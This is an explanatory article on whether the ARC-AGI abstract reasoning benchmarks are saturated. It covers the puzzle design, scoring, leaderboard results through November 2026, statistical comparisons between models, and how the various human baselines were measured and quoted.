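# Are the ARC-AGI abstract reasoning benchmarks saturated? Human baselines and what they show about model progress

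## The puzzles, the three versions and how they are scored

ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) is a series of three tests that use abstract visual puzzles to evaluate AI systems. AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019. The second followed in March 2025 and the third in March 2026. The puzzles require no special training, yet AI systems did badly on them for about five years, and AI companies came to report their scores as evidence of reasoning ability. As of December 2026, the best models score above 95% on the first two versions and, in one of two official set-ups, 100% on the third. Whether they match or surpass people depends on which people they are compared with and how those people's answers are counted.

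### What a puzzle looks like

In the first two versions, a puzzle, or "task", consists of coloured grids. The test taker sees a few pairs, typically three, each showing an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The test taker must then work out the rule and build the output grid for a new test input. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours, stored in the data files as digits from 0 to 9.

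In a small invented example, the first pair's input is a black three-by-three grid with one blue cell in the top row, and in the output the whole top row is blue. In the second pair, a green cell in the middle row becomes a green middle row, and in the third, a red cell in the bottom row becomes a red bottom row. The test input is a five-by-five grid with a yellow cell in the second row and a blue cell in the fourth. Most people would conclude that colour spreads along the row, and would draw a five-by-five grid with a yellow second row, a blue fourth row and black everywhere else. None of the pairs had a grid of that size or two coloured cells at once, so the solver has to apply the rule to a new case.

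The rules in ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, the public repository for the second version, require the right grid size and the right colour in every cell. A single black cell left in the yellow row would make the answer wrong. People and machines both get two guesses at each test grid. ARC Prize (2025) explained at the launch of the second version that some tasks are ambiguous on purpose, and that a second guess also protects against mistakes in the puzzles. If the yellow and blue cells in the invented example shared a row, the three pairs would not show which colour takes precedence, so a sensible solver would submit one grid for each.

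### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet made the puzzles to accompany his argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). AI researchers had mostly measured skill at particular tasks, such as playing Go. Chollet objected that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at one task by giving it enough training data or hand-written knowledge. Its performance on that task then reveals little about how it would handle one nobody had prepared it for.

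He proposed instead to define intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. Any comparison has to account for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it has had (its experience) and how different the new tasks are from anything it has met (generalization difficulty). If two chess players started with the same knowledge and reached the same strength, one after a thousand games and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

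Each task has its own rule, so practice on one should not reveal the next, and it gives too few examples to learn the rule from sheer volume of data. To keep prior knowledge roughly equal, Chollet restricted the tasks to what developmental psychologists call core knowledge: objects hold together, persist and can be counted; shapes have symmetries, an inside and an outside; and some things act towards goals. Children typically have these ideas before the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). The tasks need no language or facts about the world, since a puzzle that required them would partly measure what people had been taught.

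The designers also wanted tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, unlike the many tests that ask for expert knowledge. ARC Prize measures the remaining distance to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the stock of such tasks, and holds that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find any more of them. The claim that the tasks are easy for people has to be tested on people, and for the hidden tasks of the first version this testing was limited. Chollet and colleagues mention two testers, who scored 97% and 98% and together solved every task.

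### What changed in the second and third versions

Most tasks in ARC-AGI-1 involve a single transformation, like the spreading colour above. This made them vulnerable to brute-force search, in which a program tries huge numbers of candidate rules until one fits the examples. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning program in the first public competition, held in 2020, solved only 20% of the hidden tasks, but that 49% of the tasks were each solved by at least one entry. The successful entries relied mainly on brute-force search, so nearly half the test may have been solvable with computing power and little reasoning.

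ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids and the two guesses. Its makers removed the tasks that the 2020 entries had solved from the evaluation sets, and wrote new ones in which several rules apply at once and affect each other. In some, each step depends on the result of the previous one, so a solver cannot place the fifth object before placing the first four. In others, a detail of the grid, such as the colour of an outline, decides how the rule applies, or a shape is a symbol whose meaning the solver must infer from the examples. The invented puzzle would be more like an ARC-AGI-2 task if a grey mark in the corner determined whether colour spreads along the row or down the column, and if each new line stopped where it met an earlier one.

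People also take longer on such tasks. Chollet and colleagues measured an average of 2.7 minutes per completed ARC-AGI-2 task. The foundation's later paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives about 300 seconds, against 30 for a task from the first version. The two ARC-AGI-2 estimates are hard to reconcile, but on either one, calling a task "easy" is a weaker claim than it was in 2019. It now means that some untrained people can find the answer if they think for a few minutes, though the human results will show that others can't.

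ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A player might press a key, watch a square slide until it hits a wall, and begin to guess the rules. The game waits for each move, so reaction speed doesn't matter. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and works as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. The games are still restricted to core knowledge, so they contain no letters, numbers, or conventions such as green for "go".

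Players of these games have to find information by experimenting, whereas a grid puzzle shows all of it from the start. Each experiment uses a move, so the designers score action efficiency, which is how few moves a player needs to finish a level the first time they play it.

### Hidden tasks and what a percentage means

ARC-AGI only works as a test of solving new problems if the test taker hasn't seen them before, so each version has a public part and two hidden parts.

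| Number of tasks or games | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, for training | 400 | 1,000 | none |
| Public, for evaluation or demonstration | 400 | 120 | 25 |
| Semi-private | 100 | 120 | 55 |
| Private | 100 | 120 | 55 |

The semi-private set exists because commercial models run on their developers' computers. Testing one means sending it the tasks over the internet, and each time they may leak into later training data. The foundation asks developers to agree not to keep the data, but concedes that some leakage may happen over time. It reserves the private tasks for its competition, where programs run without internet access, and only a few trusted parties have access to them.

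The sets are not always equally hard, so a human score on one may not be comparable with a model score on another. In the first version, the public evaluation tasks are clearly easier than the semi-private ones. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that the program that won in 2020 solved 39% of the public tasks but only 17% of the semi-private ones. For ARC-AGI-2, the makers used human results to match the difficulty of the three evaluation sets to within about one percentage point. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's own documents conflict. Its paper describes the public games as materially easier than the hidden ones, but its current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones.

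For the first two versions, a score is roughly the share of tasks solved. In a set of 120 tasks, each is worth about 0.8 of a percentage point, so solving 115 gives 95.8%. About a third of the candidate tasks for ARC-AGI-2 had more than one test grid, and the written rules count a task as solved only if every test grid is right. But published results include scores such as 34.5% on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, which no whole number of solved tasks can produce, so the scoring presumably gives partial credit when a model gets one of two grids right.

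An ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of moves a model makes on each level with a human baseline, so a model can finish every game and still score low. Under ARC Prize's published scoring rules, a model that finished every game but took twice the baseline number of moves on every level would score 25%. A score of 60% on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore not comparable to 60% on ARC-AGI-2.

### The foundation, its leaderboard and its competition

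The ARC Prize Foundation ("ARC Prize") is a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up in 2024. It writes the tasks, runs the human studies and tests the models. Donors, including AI companies, fund this work. The foundation says donors get no special access to hidden tasks and no influence over results. A panel of three outside academics reviews its methods.

The foundation publishes two kinds of results that news reports tend not to distinguish. The verified leaderboard shows mostly commercial models, which the foundation itself tests on the semi-private set. For the first two versions, a model receives the task and returns a grid, by default without web search or the ability to run code. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation reports two set-ups separately because they differ in how a model keeps its notes and reasoning from one move to the next.

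The competition, also called the ARC Prize, runs on the data-science platform Kaggle. Entrants' programs run offline, on limited hardware and within a time limit (12 hours in 2025). Scores on the private set decide the winners, who must publish their code. Competition results can differ widely from those the foundation verifies. In the 2025 competition, the best entry solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks at a computing cost of $0.20 per task. Late that year, the foundation verified a score of 54% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro with extra software around it, at $31 per task. The gap has since narrowed. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry of December 2026 reached 91.25%.

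### Four ways to state how well people do

People quote at least four different numbers as "the human score". The average individual score is the share of attempted tasks that a typical participant solves. A panel score is the share of tasks that at least a set number of people in a group, usually two, solved. The best individual score is what one strong solver achieves alone, such as the 98% often quoted for ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-3 also has a median efficiency, which is the median number of moves used by the players who finished a level.

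Human scores on the same test can differ greatly depending on how they are calculated. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2, its table of starting scores listed two human results: 100%, because each task had been solved by at least two participants, and 60%, the average score. Other calculations of the average range from about half to three quarters, depending on which tasks are included and whether whole tasks or single test grids are counted.

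The two rows are consistent. If nine people each try the same 120 tasks and each solve 60, and every task has at least two solvers, the panel figure is 100% and the average is 50%. A model that solved 80% of those tasks would beat all nine people and still score twenty points below the "human" 100%.

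## What it means for a benchmark to be saturated, and where the scores stand

People use "saturated" in at least four senses, and much of the disagreement over whether ARC-AGI is saturated comes from mixing them. Some writers would call a benchmark saturated once models outscore people, while others would wait until models had no room left to improve. These definitions can give different answers, because a model can outscore every person who took a test and still fall short of the maximum score.

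### Four uses of one word

In the most literal sense, a benchmark is saturated when the best scores are close to the highest achievable score. That maximum may be below 100%. If the answer key is wrong for three tasks in a set of 100, a perfect solver gets 97%, and a model at 97% has no room to improve. An ambiguous task also lowers the maximum if both of the solver's guesses are sensible but neither matches the key.

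Many people instead call a test saturated once models score above a human baseline. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, rejects this definition because human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured, and because models that have all passed human level may still differ from one another.

They call a benchmark saturated when the top scores are near the ceiling and too close together to separate statistically. If the top scores bunch together well below the ceiling, they call it stagnation. ARC-AGI-3 looked stagnant in the spring of 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. A test on which every model scores near zero is a poor way to rank them, but this one left a lot of room for improvement, and models climbed most of the scale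 within four months.

A benchmark can also be saturated under some conditions but not others. The best commercial models may have no room left to improve while small models, cheap models, or programs that must run offline still fail most of the tasks. Whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated also depends on the harness, the software around a model that passes it observations, stores its notes and sends its moves.

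The word "saturated" can mislead when used loosely. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the technology news site The Decoder called the two older versions "effectively saturated". But the best ARC-AGI-2 score on record was 89.2% in early June and 95.8% by November, so scores on that version still had room to rise in March, at least in the literal sense.

### Why headroom doesn't depend on people

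A benchmark's headroom is the distance between the best current score and the highest attainable one, regardless of how well people do. In the autumn of 2026, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%. Both had passed the 60% human average from that version's launch, but the 34-point gap between them shows that the benchmark could still clearly distinguish between models above that average.

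A test can also be saturated while models still score below the human baseline. Suppose three of a test's 100 tasks are faulty, and its human baseline of 98% comes from a cleaner set of similar tasks. Models could never reach that baseline, and once they scored 97%, the test could no longer measure further progress.

Human testing can still show that tasks are solvable. At least two people solved each ARC-AGI-2 task, so there can't be many broken ones, and the attainable maximum should be at or near 100%. The best model, at 95.8%, is about five tasks short of that maximum. This inference depends only on each task having a few successful solvers, so it would hold just as well if the average person had scored 20%.

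ARC-AGI-3 is a partial exception, because its designers based the scale on human play. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. A later model could need half as many moves and still get 100%, so the score may stop rising while models continue to improve.

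### The scores in November 2026

These are selected rows from the ARC Prize results page, whose latest entry is from 20 November 2026. A dash means the page lists no score.

| Date (2026) | Model | Developer | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Nov | GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| 10 Nov | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| 9 Nov | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
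| 5 Nov | Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| 17 Oct | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| 28 Sep | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| 21 Sep | Grok 4.7 | xAI | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| 2 Sep | GPT-6 | OpenAI | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 24 Jul | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 9 Jul | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
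| 9 Jun | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 98.5% | 89.2% | — |

The page doesn't list the harness used for its ARC-AGI-3 column, but we can infer it for the leaders. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every model and carries forward only the notes the model selects. It scored 99.9% with the provider adapter, which uses the developer's own method of preserving reasoning between moves, so the column's 99.95% must be the adapter score. GPT-6.2's score in the column must also come from the adapter, because it scored 70.3% with the standard harness, according to Faisal. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard harness, so its 97.72% presumably comes from the adapter as well.

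The July figures are probably standard-harness scores, since the foundation only announced in September that it would report scores from both harnesses. The harness is unknown for DeepSeek's model and the other weak performers, so the column may well mix the two. This complicates the most striking comparison in the table. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small tie on ARC-AGI-1 and are two points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. Either ARC-AGI-3 measures something that the first two versions don't, or the two models used different harnesses, or both.

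Even ARC-AGI-1, the oldest version, remains a usable test for weaker models, whose scores on it still vary widely. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 22.7% in October, and Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 74.0%.

### Why so many models stop at exactly 98.5%

The highest ARC-AGI-1 score on the full results page is 98.5%, shared by ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic dated June to November. These models are not equally good, since their ARC-AGI-2 scores range from 89.2% to 95.8%.

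A score of 98.5% on the 100 semi-private tasks is one and a half tasks short of full marks. With partial credit, a model could get this score by failing one task and half of another.

Chance is a poor explanation for why the models' scores stop at the same point. If a model had an independent 1.5% chance of failing each of 100 tasks, it would score 99% or 100% more than half the time. With this many strong models, several should have reached those scores by luck. The models are more likely all failing the same one or two tasks.

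If so, the answer key could be wrong, the examples could allow more than two reasonable answers, or the tasks could be sound but too hard for every current model. Human results don't rule out the first two. Two testers solved every hidden ARC-AGI-1 task between them, but ARC Prize hand-picked the semi-private set only in mid-2024, and the testers may have worked on the other hidden set.

The models' wrong answers would help show whether the unsolved tasks are faulty or just hard. If models from three companies all submitted the same "wrong" grid, the answer key would be suspect, or at least the task would be ambiguous. If their answers differed, the task would more likely be hard. The results page gives only totals, and there is no public evidence that the tasks are faulty, so the cause of the plateau is unknown. The cause hardly matters for judging saturation, because the leaders on ARC-AGI-1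 are tied and have at most 1.5 points left to gain.

### How much a gap between two models means

On ARC-AGI-2 the leaders aren't tied, but the gaps between them are small, and so is the test. The usual way to judge such gaps is to treat the 120 tasks as a sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks, and to ask how much a model's score would change with a different sample. For a model that solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error is

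√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 120, the standard error is √(0.0475/120), or about 2 percentage points. The difference between two models' scores includes the sampling error of both, so its standard error is larger, at about 2.9 points for GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2. Their scores differ by 2.0 points, but the gap would have to be about 5.6 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

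This calculation treats the two scores as independent, but both models faced the same tasks. If they tend to fail the same ones, the comparison is more precise than the formula implies, though still not precise enough to establish the ranking. Even if Fable 5.2 failed every task that GPT-6.2 failed, the lead would come from only two or three further tasks that Fable 5.2 failed. With independent samples, the foundation would need more than 900 tasks to establish a 2-point gap at this level.

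The gap between GPT-6.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 is 17.7 points, or more than four standard errors, so ARC-AGI-2 still separates the leaders from models further behind.

Akhtar and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into an index. They take the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores, divide it by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio *R*, and calculate exp(−*R*²). The index is 1 when the top five are tied and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. On ARC-AGI-1 the top five all score 98.5%, so the index is 1.

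Whether ARC-AGI-2 counts as saturated depends on how the study treats the number of tasks. The top five scores range from 93.8% to 95.8%. With the ordinary standard error, the index is about 0.61, which the study labels moderate saturation. By default, however, the study replaces the number of tasks with its square root, so 120 tasks count as about 11. The index then rises to about 0.96, which the study labels very high. When the researchers switched between the two settings, only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks kept the same label, although their ranking hardly changed. The study makes the adjustment because a few benchmarks have enormous test sets and would otherwise look unsaturated because of their size alone. This is a sensible way to compare benchmarks of very different sizes, but it overstates the noise in any one of them, so 0.61 is the better guide to how uncertain the ARC-AGI-2 ranking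 is.

A second problem with the index is that it uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so it can't distinguish a test that models have mastered from one on which they are all stuck. Because of this limitation, which the study acknowledges, the index can't replace a look at the scores themselves. The study's data are also too old to settle whether ARC-AGI is saturated now. It classed ARC-AGI as unsaturated based on scores that 2026 models have since surpassed.

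Two of its findings are relevant to ARC-AGI. Benchmarks with more test items tended to be less saturated, which is consistent with the difficulty of telling good models apart using only 100 or 120 tasks. Hiding the test data made no measurable difference to saturation, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so that evidence is weak.

Improvement on ARC-AGI-2 has slowed accordingly. In December 2025 the best commercial model without extra software, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%, according to ARC Prize. Six months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 89.2%. From GPT-5.6 in July to GPT-6.2 in November, the best score rose by only 3.3 points, or four tasks. Scores were already so close to the maximum that they could not have risen much, even if OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those four months.

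### From below 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3

The top score on the third version rose from below 1% to 100% in eight months. Zeng and colleagues report that the best verified score was 0.51% at launch in March 2026. GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% on 9 July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July, GPT-6 reached 99.9% on 2 September, and GPT-6.2 reached 100% on 17 November.

Part of that jump comes from a change in the test conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that news reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with the earlier 7.8% without mentioning that the 99.9% came from the provider adapter and the 7.8% from the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that GPT-5.6 did much better when it could keep its reasoning between moves.

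With the standard harness alone, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.78% in July to 62.7% in September and 70.3% in November. This was slower than the rise in the headline scores, but still very fast. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with this harness, at 81.2%. That leaves about 19 points of headroom, compared with none with the adapter, where the two leading models rank in the opposite order.

The formula for sampling error doesn't apply directly to the adapter scores, because games aren't scored simply as right or wrong. But if each of the 55 semi-private games counts equally, each is worth 1.8 points, so GPT-6.2's 2.3-point lead over Fable 5.2 amounts to little more than one game. GPT-6's results also suggest some noise, since it scored 99.9% at its "high" reasoning setting but 98.6% at "max", which should have been at least as good. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore at the top of its scale with the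 adapter and no longer separates the best few models, whereas the standard harness still leaves room for higher scores and separates those models reasonably well.

Specialised software had brought the public games to that point even earlier. By the end of July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed several systems at 99% or more on the 25 public games, including one at 99.9% for $654 and one at 100% for $2,986. In most of these systems, a language model writes a small program that simulates the game, checks it against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. Zeng and colleagues' system works in a similar way and reached 99% with Anthropic's models. When a game scored below 80, their procedure reran it with a stronger model and kept the better score, which is more generous than a single attempt. Anyone can also study the public games while building a harness, so these results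 show less about unfamiliar games than the semi-private scores do. They still show that models available in July could play such games efficiently with enough help.

### Small, cheap and offline systems

The Kaggle competition measures how well a system can do without a commercial model behind it. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* listed the computing budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. The target on ARC-AGI-2 was 85%, which nobody had come near in 2025.

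The foundation released the 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks and shared a $150,000 bonus. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, against 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The result also won Chen a grand prize, which EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes as the first in the history of ARC-AGI. Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, but that competition's $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

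Chen's score is 4.6 points below GPT-6.2's. The two scores come from different hidden sets, but the makers matched the difficulty of those sets to within about a point, and the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points. So the data can't firmly separate a program that runs offline on a small budget from the best commercial model. A year earlier, cheap, open systems still did poorly on ARC-AGI-2, which was the natural argument against calling it saturated. That argument no longer holds under the competition's limits, but it does hold for the offline version of ARC-AGI-3, where more than a quarter of the scale is left.

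The benchmarks leave more room for improvement when systems work under tighter limits. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small neural network that learned only from the ARC puzzles, in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It solved 44% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% in ARC-AGI-2. Vakde considers the benchmark unsaturated as a test of data efficiency, meaning how much a system can learn from few examples, and excludes large language models from the comparison because they have been trained on so much other material. A larger network of 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, has since reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, a big improvement that still leaves most of the test unsolved.

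Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, set an even stricter limit by using no neural network. Their program searches for short rules that reproduce the examples. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at a cost of $0.000035 each, thousands of times less than the competition allows. Combined with a leading neural entry from 2025, it scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. Researchers studying how to learn from little data, or reasoning that a person can read line by line, can therefore still use these puzzles to measure progress, even though the largest models solve nearly all of them.

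## The average person as the baseline

When people say that a model has reached human level on ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2, they usually mean that it matches the average individual score. Nearly all the averages people cite come from three studies, two of ARC-AGI-1 by researchers at New York University and one of ARC-AGI-2 by the ARC Prize Foundation. The results range from about 50% to 84%. Much of that spread comes from which tasks people got, how many tries they had and how the researchers paid them.

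### An 84% average on easy tasks

Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and flexible*, published the first measurements of how well people solve these puzzles. They recruited 95 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave each ten tasks from a pool of 40. Workers were paid $7.50 plus a possible $1 bonus for a session that took 41 minutes on average. They had three tries at each task and learned after each try whether it was right. On average, 83.8% of the people who tried a task solved it.

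The 40 tasks came from the public training set, which is easier than the public evaluation set. The researchers also included only tasks with one test grid and an output no larger than 15 by 15 cells. They report that the program that won the 2020 competition solved 57.5% of these 40 tasks, but only about 20% of the hidden ones. The difference in difficulty may not be as large for people, but an 84% average on the 40 is still weak evidence of how the same workers would have done on the tasks used to score AI systems.

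Results varied a lot even on this easy selection. The most common individual score was ten out of ten, but more than 60% of the people who tried the hardest task failed it.

### 1,729 workers and all 800 public tasks

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to all 400 training and all 400 public evaluation tasks. It is still the best evidence on how the average person does on the first version. The researchers recruited 1,729 Mechanical Turk workers through a service that screens for reliable participants. Most workers got five random tasks from one of the two sets and earned $10, again with a possible $1 bonus. About 12 people tried each training task and about 10 each evaluation task.

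| Average share of tasks solved | One try | Two tries | Three tries | Three tries, range allowing for drop-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 59.9% | 72.6% | 76.2% | 73.3–77.2% |
| Public evaluation tasks | 47.8% | 60.2% | 64.2% | 55.9–68.9% |

The figure people usually quote is 64.2%, but it allows three tries. Models get two, so 60.2% is the better comparison.

The last column of the table accounts for workers who quit. In the evaluation group, 242 of 946 people left before finishing, more than twice the rate in the training group. If they left because the puzzles were too hard, the average is too high. LeGris and colleagues therefore calculated it twice more, first counting every missing task as a failure and then as a success. They consider both assumptions unrealistic, but the two results are 13 points apart, so the study doesn't support a figure as precise as 64.2%.

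People also varied widely around the average. A third of the evaluation group solved every task they tried, and a sixth solved none. Some of this variation must be luck, since most people had only five tasks.

These tasks are also all public, whereas the foundation scores commercial models on the semi-private set, which is harder, at least for programs. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that the first version never had an official human baseline, measured under consistent conditions, for its hidden tasks. If those tasks are harder for people too, the average Mechanical Turk worker would score below 60% on them.

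### How 85% became a human score

When the ARC Prize competition launched in June 2024, it offered $500,000 for a program that scored at least 85% on the private tasks. The organisers also presented 85% as a human result. *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, quotes their claim that "Humans easily score 85% in ARC". No study had found that figure, and the nearest measurement was the 83.8% that Johnson and colleagues found on their 40 easy tasks.

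Outsiders noticed the problem quickly. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, pointed out that the 85% baseline was for training tasks and that there was no baseline for the much harder public evaluation tasks. Mitchell (2024), in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, linked the threshold to the New York study, though she wasn't sure exactly how the organisers had chosen it. She thought 84% was probably an overestimate for the harder sets.

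In a passage from their website that Mitchell quotes, the organisers wrote that 85% was high enough to count the benchmark as solved and low enough to allow for its imperfections. They didn't mention human performance. This was a reasonable way to set a prize threshold, which doesn't need to be based on a human study. The organisers later used the same threshold for ARC-AGI-2, where their own average for people was 60%. But many people kept treating 85% as the human score, and six months after the launch, that belief shaped how they understood the best-known result in the benchmark's history.

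### The o3 result against different baselines

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize and OpenAI announced that a preview of o3, OpenAI's new reasoning model, had scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. The low-compute run sampled 6 answers per task and the high-compute run sampled 1,024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public training tasks. ARC Prize's page now lists the cost per task as $26 for the low-compute run and $4,560 for the high-compute run, while Chollet and colleagues give $200 and $20,000.

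ARC Prize described o3 as "arguably approaching human-level performance" on these puzzles. Press reports were less careful. Mathew's *OpenAI’s o3 system has reached human level on a test* gave o3's score as 85% and called it "on par with the average human score".

By then the study by LeGris and colleagues had been out for three months. The table compares three o3 scores on the semi-private tasks with the human figures available at the time. The last column is for the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, at its medium setting.

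| Human figure | o3 preview, cheaper run (75.7%) | o3 preview, expensive run (87.5%) | Released o3 (53%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85%, the prize threshold | below | above | below |
| 83.8%, 40 easy training tasks, three tries | below | above | below |
| 76.2%, all training tasks, three tries | just below | above | below |
| 64.2%, public evaluation tasks, three tries | above | above | below |
| 60.2%, public evaluation tasks, two tries | above | above | below |

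Only o3's expensive run reached the 85% human baseline, and it did so by just 2.5 points. The cheaper run was already more than 15 points above the 60.2% baseline. The gap is wider on the public evaluation set, where o3 faced the same tasks as people and scored 82.8% and 91.5%. The announcement used a baseline that was too high, so it understated how o3 compared with an average online worker.

In March 2025, ARC Prize changed its own figure for the average person to 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1. The new figure appeared in a table of starting scores for ARC-AGI-2, one row above the 75.7% scored by o3's cheaper run. The table's notes describe all its scores as two-try results, but 64.2% is the three-try average.

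Programs running offline on modest hardware may have caught up with the average Mechanical Turk worker even before o3. In the competition that ended in November 2024, the best entry scored 55.5% on the private tasks, and the best entry eligible for a prize scored 53.5%. Both are below the two-try human average of 60.2%, but after allowing for drop-out, that average could be anywhere from 52.4% to 65.4%. It was also measured on tasks that are probably easier than the private ones, so the average worker would probably score lower on the private tasks.

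OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The released model scored 53%, below every average in the table, so the claim that "o3 reached human level" is true only of the preview, which was never available to the public.

### The foundation's own study for ARC-AGI-2

For the second version, the foundation tested people itself, in person. Chollet and colleagues report that 407 people took part in 515 sessions between November 2024 and May 2025. Up to 34 people at a time worked individually at computers in a conference room. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $150, plus $5 for every task solved. Before bonuses, the hourly pay was roughly four times that in the study by LeGris and colleagues.

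The participants worked on candidate tasks, many of which were never included in the benchmark. The foundation counted results by test pair, meaning one test grid and its correct answer, rather than by task. People made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test pairs, and 8,277 of those attempts (62%) succeeded. That averages 26 pairs attempted and 16 solved per session.

The foundation describes the participants as members of the general public in San Diego. They had also volunteered to spend an hour and a half on puzzles, and only 70% of those who registered turned up. People who dislike puzzles probably stayed away. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between performance and occupation, programming skill, mathematical background or experience with puzzles. They take this as a sign that the tasks measure general problem-solving. They may be right, but the participants rated their own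 backgrounds, and a self-selected group may not vary enough to reveal a relationship.

### Five averages from one study

The averages quoted from this study differ because each counts something different.

| Average | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 62% | All attempts at all candidate test pairs, including rejected ones |
| 75% | Attempts at the tasks that were kept, averaged task by task |
| 66% | Attempts at the test pairs that were kept, pooled together |
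| 60% | The launch table of March 2025, labelled as semi-private tasks |
| About 53% | Solvers per semi-private task, divided by the stated number of people who tried it |

The 75% and the 66% differ partly because they weight tasks differently. Suppose ten people try one task and four solve it, while two people try another and both solve it. Averaging the two tasks' success rates, 40% and 100%, gives 70%. Pooling all the attempts gives 50%, because six of twelve succeeded. Neither the 75% nor the 66% is a good baseline for models, since both seem to include the public training set, where the makers put the tasks that most people solved easily.

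The 60% figure refers to the tasks used to test models. But ARC Prize published the figure about two months before the last test session, so it can't include data from that session.

The 53% figure is recalculated from the full study. The paper's chart of how many people solved each task implies an average of about 4.8 solvers per semi-private task. According to the foundation's summary, 9 or 10 people tried each task, which gives an average success rate of about 53% with 9 people or 48% with 10.

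But that divisor may be wrong. The 13,405 attempts average 7.3 for each of the 1,848 test pairs, or 9.5 for each of the 1,417 tasks that Chollet and colleagues mention in the summary. So "9 or 10 participants" may be the number of attempts per task, which would count a person twice if they tried both grids of a two-grid task. If about 7.3 people tried a typical semi-private task, 4.8 solvers would make the average 66%.

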